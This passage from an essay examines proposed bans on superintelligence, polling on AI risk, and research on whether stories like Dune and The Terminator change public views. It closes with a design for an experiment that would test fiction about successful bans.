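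Opponents answer that nobody has shown that superintelligence would want to harm people, and that engineers have usually made machines safe by building them and correcting their faults. A ban would also delay the benefits of superintelligence. In a remark quoted by The Blaze, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared worries about AI with the Catholic clergy's fear of the printing press. He thought the clergy were right that the press would weaken their grip on Europe and cause religious conflict, but that society made progress because of it. Poulos calls this a terrible argument because it makes slaughter sound acceptable for the sake of progress. The comparison also works only if people can recover from the harm, which supporters of a ban doubt in the case of superintelligence. But LeCun is right that authorities often call something dangerous when it mainly threatens them, and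 a body with the power to inspect every large computer in the world would be tempted to do the same.

Counting only the lives of people alive today, delaying superintelligence is worthwhile if the expected number of lives saved by reducing the chance of extinction is greater than the number of deaths superintelligence would have prevented during the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence prevented a tenth of those deaths, a twenty-year delay would mean 120 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would need to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 1.5 percentage points to make up for them. If superintelligence prevented half of all deaths, the reduction would need to be at least 7.5 points.

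Supporters would say that even these figures are too high, because narrow AI could prevent some of the deaths during the ban and extinction would also prevent all future generations. Opponents would say that r could be negative. A ban that only careful countries obeyed might leave superintelligence to the most reckless ones, and a war over a suspected data centre could kill millions without making anyone safer. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence, so 7.5 points would seem a very low threshold to him. LeCun has put the danger below that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and on his estimate even a perfectly enforced ban could not reduce the risk by close to 1.5 points.

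## Whether such stories change what people think

Most people have never tried to estimate the risk from superintelligence, and critics of AI bans often suspect that the public's views of it come from films. This suspicion combines three claims: that people know stories about dangerous machines, that the stories change their opinions, and that the changed opinions are mistaken. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, since someone might fear AI because of *The Terminator* and still be right to fear it.

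### Who knows the stories

Most people have probably seen a film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure combines the three, so it is weak evidence about films. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans where they learned about AI, the top sources included social media, traditional news and science communicators.

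Far fewer people probably know a story about a ban on thinking machines. Even Denis Villeneuve's two *Dune* films, from 2021 and 2024, barely mention why nobody has a computer.

The most detailed evidence about which ideas people know is from Britain. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the United Kingdom. Those who had heard of AI read eight statements about what it might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears. They said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, then rated from 1 to 10 how concerned or excited it made them and how likely it was to come true. Each of the last three columns of the table counts only people who chose one of the three most extreme scores in that column's direction.

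| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
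| Please people so well that they prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Improve medicine until people can live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The four best-known ideas were also the four that people most often thought likely. That fits the theory that repeatedly hearing a story makes it feel probable, but it could also be because journalists write more about things that are likely to happen. However, as many people worried about preferring AI to human company as about over-reliance, though only a fifth had heard of the first idea and more than half had heard of the second. Evidently people can worry about an idea the first time they hear it.

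Only 14 people mentioned fiction in their answers. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film that may have come to mind only because its title repeats the words in the question. The low count is weak evidence against the influence of fiction because people often forget where they got an idea.

### How a story persuades

Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". An absorbed reader has less attention to spare for objections than someone reading an argument, who can stop at each step and object. The absorbed reader also has less wish to object, because arguing would spoil the experience. A story also leaves vivid pictures in the memory, and people tend to think an event likely if they can easily picture it.

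The American psychologists Green and Brock tested the effects of being absorbed in a story in four experiments, published in 2000, with 97, 69, 274 and 258 participants. OnFiction's *Transportation into Narrative Worlds* (2014) describes one of their stories, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a small girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers rated how absorbed they were and answered questions about their beliefs. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs more consistent with the story, and in the second experiment they also noticed fewer false notes in it.

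People who already feared such attacks may have found the story more gripping, which could also explain these results. The fourth experiment addressed this by having some participants look for language that a fourth-grader (about nine years old) might not understand. These participants became less absorbed, and their beliefs matched the story less closely. This is better evidence that absorption affects beliefs, though people looking for hard words may also miss the point of a story.

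Telling readers that a story is fiction seems to do little to stop it from changing their beliefs. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, an account of a murder changed beliefs by the same amount whether people read it as a short story or as a newspaper article. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) reviews later research, including an experiment in which people learned after reading a story that it was false. They thought badly of an author who had deceived them on purpose, but their attitudes had still moved towards the story's.

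According to Green and Appel, readers are most likely to adopt a story's general claims and least likely to adopt details that belong only to the fictional world. A reader of *Dune* might well come to believe that people who let machines think for them end up enslaved, but won't start to believe the Spacing Guild exists.

Stories don't clearly persuade people better than plain facts. Green and Appel cite one analysis of many studies in which statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on what people intended to do. In a review of messages about vaccination, stories persuaded people more than statistics about half the time, and the effects were usually very small.

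### Killer robots and science-fiction fans

Few experiments have tested whether science fiction changes opinions about AI policy. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published one in 2018 and summarised it on the politics website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They also asked which of several popular science-fiction films and series, some featuring killer robots, people had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have the stories in mind when judging the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's opinions of them.

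Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Asking the film questions first strengthened this opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans dislike these weapons because of what the weapons might do, not because of films.

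That seems right about the label, since an earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the words "killer robots" didn't change support for a campaign to ban them. The result about films is harder to interpret. A few questions can remind people of *The Terminator* but can't undo the effect of having seen it, so if films had frightened nearly everyone years ago, this experiment would have missed it. People also chose how much science fiction to watch, and keen viewers may differ from others in many ways. An effect that appears only in a small subgroup is also more likely to be a fluke.

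Stories can affect people's political views in ways that have little to do with the story's subject. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris ran three experiments on dystopian fiction. The fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but didn't reduce their trust in politics. Most fictional societies that ban AI are oppressive, so a novel about one might make readers more sympathetic to rebels without changing their view of AI.

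Public surveys can also miss a story that influences a few important people. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether it could happen, and the general reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The next year Reagan signed an order on protecting government computers. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons and attended its events to study how fiction affects people closer to policy.

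### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that asks about a person's circumstances and then helps them write a story about their own life after an imagined event. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, participants imagined waiting 14 months for an appointment because of cuts to the training of medical specialists. In the second, with 894 people, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. For comparison, some participants instead read a ready-made story about the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

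Writing about their own lives made people feel closer to both risks than reading the ready-made story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average writer would feel closer to the risk than about 64% of the readers. The effect on policy views, again compared with the ready-made story, varied much more: 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on support for science funding was only 0.10 and could have been chance. People who knew little about science funding changed their views most.

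People can therefore feel that a danger is much closer without changing what they want the government to do. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the satellite experiment measured opinion in more detail. But AI is probably more like science funding, since most people had heard a great deal about it by 2026, so a story about AI might change policy views only slightly. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested such a story.

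Polls show that Americans are already worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February 2026, while only 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 64%, from an October poll. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

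Yet the Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on that poll, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. If films about rebellious machines had formed these opinions, one would expect people to worry more about the machines themselves. The public's view is closer to Mohiam's account, in which men used machines to enslave other men, than to the prequels, in which the machines enslave humanity.

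Support for a ban depends heavily on which alternatives a pollster offers. On 3 September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that goes well beyond Sanders's earlier one on data centres. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sanders's office. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that more than two-thirds of voters in a poll of over 1,300 agreed with this proposal. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

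Voters are much less likely to choose an AI ban when the alternative is safety standards than when it is no rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. Given a choice between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. Given a choice between a temporary ban and no rules at all, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no rules. The fuller *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) shows a similar change in support for banning local data centres, which fell from 57% to 38% once standards were an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

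Some of these pollsters have an interest in the result. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* it reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Respondents rated human extinction or enfeeblement, and concentration of power, highest among the reasons not to develop such AI. Pew doesn't campaign for a ban, and its figures also show widespread worry.

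None of these polls can show whether fiction contributed, but their timing suggests it wasn't the main cause. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2018 Gallup survey in which 76% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. The famous films about killer machines were already decades old by then. The polls used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but if Americans have become more worried since 2018, the most likely reason is AI itself.

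### Fictional evidence

If a story changes someone's opinion, the new opinion may be correct, but only by luck if the story was their only reason for it. In a 2007 essay on fictional evidence, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against treating events in a story as if they showed what would happen in reality. Unlike a historian describing a war, a novelist chooses what happens, so a novel is evidence mainly about what its writer found plausible or exciting. The warning also applies to people who know that a film is invented, because they may still start from its plot and adjust it a little when they should have started somewhere else.

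Detail makes the problem worse, because each added detail makes a plot less likely but easier to picture. If a plot depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80% chance, the whole plot has only about an 11% chance. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be broken off. The second group gave the higher estimate, although its scenario was only one way relations could end.

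Opponents of a ban can make the same mistake. Someone who points to the dukes in *Dune* as proof that giving up AI leads to feudalism is relying on fictional evidence as much as someone who points to Omnius.

Gwern Branwen considers *Dune* an especially poor guide to policy. He doubts that anyone could train a mentat, and he says Herbert based much of the book on ideas that were pseudoscience or have since turned out to be false. One example is inherited memory, which Branwen believes Herbert took seriously as an explanation of how crowds and aristocracies hold together. He also thinks Herbert barely describes the Jihad, so readers fill the gaps with their own beliefs. The revolt Herbert does describe is against people who used machines, whereas Branwen is concerned with AI that acts on its own.

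The invented history in *Dune* is a poor basis for predicting the effects of a real treaty, but people can test its characters' arguments without trusting their source. Mohiam claims that thinking machines give their owners power over everyone else. Her claim doesn't depend on inherited memory, and historians could compare it with what happened after other inventions.

Stories can also widen the range of futures people consider. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) credits fiction with this and with raising difficult ethical questions, but warns that it can fix attention on extremes and that popular stories can crowd out subtler ones. Avin adds that experts also tend to predict the future of AI poorly. Fiction therefore doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth reading alongside their predictions.

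A story can suggest a risk to check for without showing that the risk is likely. The staged attack in *Star Trek: Picard* is not evidence of how often people fake disasters, but it might prompt a government to ask who would investigate an attack before it became the reason for a ban. Fiction can also point out less obvious drawbacks of a ban. An economist would probably list slower growth first, but Vinge's Focus and the servitors of *Warhammer 40,000* are reminders that a ban could tempt people to use other people as machines.

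### Why successful bans make dull plots

A ban that works quietly gives a writer little material, because nobody builds a machine and the inspectors find nothing. A plot needs trouble, so somebody breaks the ban, or its enforcers turn out to be cruel or corrupt. Avin points out more generally that writers have to entertain people to earn a living, and that good entertainment isn't necessarily a useful guide to the future.

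The effect on readers could be large. Suppose a share w of the bans that writers imagine work quietly, and writers turn these into stories only a tenth as often as bans that fail or lead to tyranny. Quiet successes then make up 0.1w / (0.1w + 1 − w) of the bans that readers encounter. If half of the imagined bans work, about one in eleven of those that readers encounter will be a success. If nine in ten work, successes will still be slightly outnumbered. The tenth is a guess, and w describes only what writers imagine, which may be nothing like what would happen.

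A few fictional bans do work. Erewhon's has lasted for centuries and hardly anyone wants to end it, but Butler uses it to make the Erewhonians look foolish. The Parting Promise in *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* also works well, but Mosscap's story begins when the long separation ends. Successful bans in the real world attract even less attention. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had begun to use them widely. The ban has largely held, but few people have heard of it.

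Readers may absorb this pattern over many years. Green and Appel describe research in which people who watched a lot of television tended to overestimate the likelihood of violence. But watching crime fiction was also associated with a stronger belief that the world is just, presumably because fictional culprits usually get caught. Endings therefore seem to matter as well as events, and someone who has read twenty novels in which a ban collapses might come to expect all bans to collapse.

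Stories about AI are selected for drama too. A machine that works reliably for forty years is no more dramatic than a ban that nobody breaks. Fiction therefore probably exaggerates both the danger of AI and the danger of banning it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### How to test a story about a successful ban

No study seems to have tested how people respond to a story in which a ban on AI succeeds. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes a method that could. Researchers would simulate technologies that don't exist yet, assign people at random to different versions of the future, and record how they behave as well as what they think. The three researchers did something similar with fully driverless cars before anyone could buy one. They presented participants with possible rules for whom a car should save in an unavoidable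 crash, then measured how much participants supported governments imposing those rules and how willing they were to buy the cars.

A study of bans could use five groups:

| Group | What participants would read |
|---|---|
| Quiet success | A doctor in 2060 tries to identify a patient's illness. General AI has been illegal for decades, the ban works, and people rarely think about it |
| Oppressive success | The same plot, but the ban works because police search homes and encourage neighbours to inform on one another |
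| Failure | The same plot, but the doctor finds out that a rival hospital has a forbidden AI |
| Facts only | A plain description of the society in the first story, with no plot |
| Comparison | The same medical plot, with no mention of AI or a ban |

The illness would provide suspense in every story, so the quiet success wouldn't have to be dull. Researchers should still use Green and Brock's questions to check that all the stories were equally absorbing. They would also need several plots for each group, since a result from a single plot might depend on one likeable doctor. Comparing the first group with the fourth would show whether a story adds anything to the facts.

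Afterwards, participants would choose between a permanent ban on superintelligence, mandatory safety standards and no new rules. They would also estimate how likely a ban would be to last fifty years and how much surveillance it would require. To measure behaviour, the researchers could give each person five dollars and let them donate any of it to a group campaigning for or against a ban. A second survey a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

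The study would have to be fairly large. If a story changed policy views by only 0.16 standard deviations, as in the science-funding experiment, each group would need about 613 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two groups, or roughly 3,000 people across all groups. Detecting an effect of 0.54 standard deviations, as with satellites, would take only about 54 people per group.

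A simulation could test behaviour more directly than a donation. Groups of ten might spend an afternoon on paid work after agreeing to use only narrow AI. Each member would also have secret access to a more capable assistant that could earn them extra money. The researchers could count how many people cheated and how many reported a cheat, and see whether the story participants had read affected either number.

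Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that people often mispredict their own feelings, even about familiar situations, and that an imagined future may never arrive. A participant might approve of the ban while reading about the doctor but feel differently as a patient waiting weeks for a diagnosis that an AI could have made in a minute.
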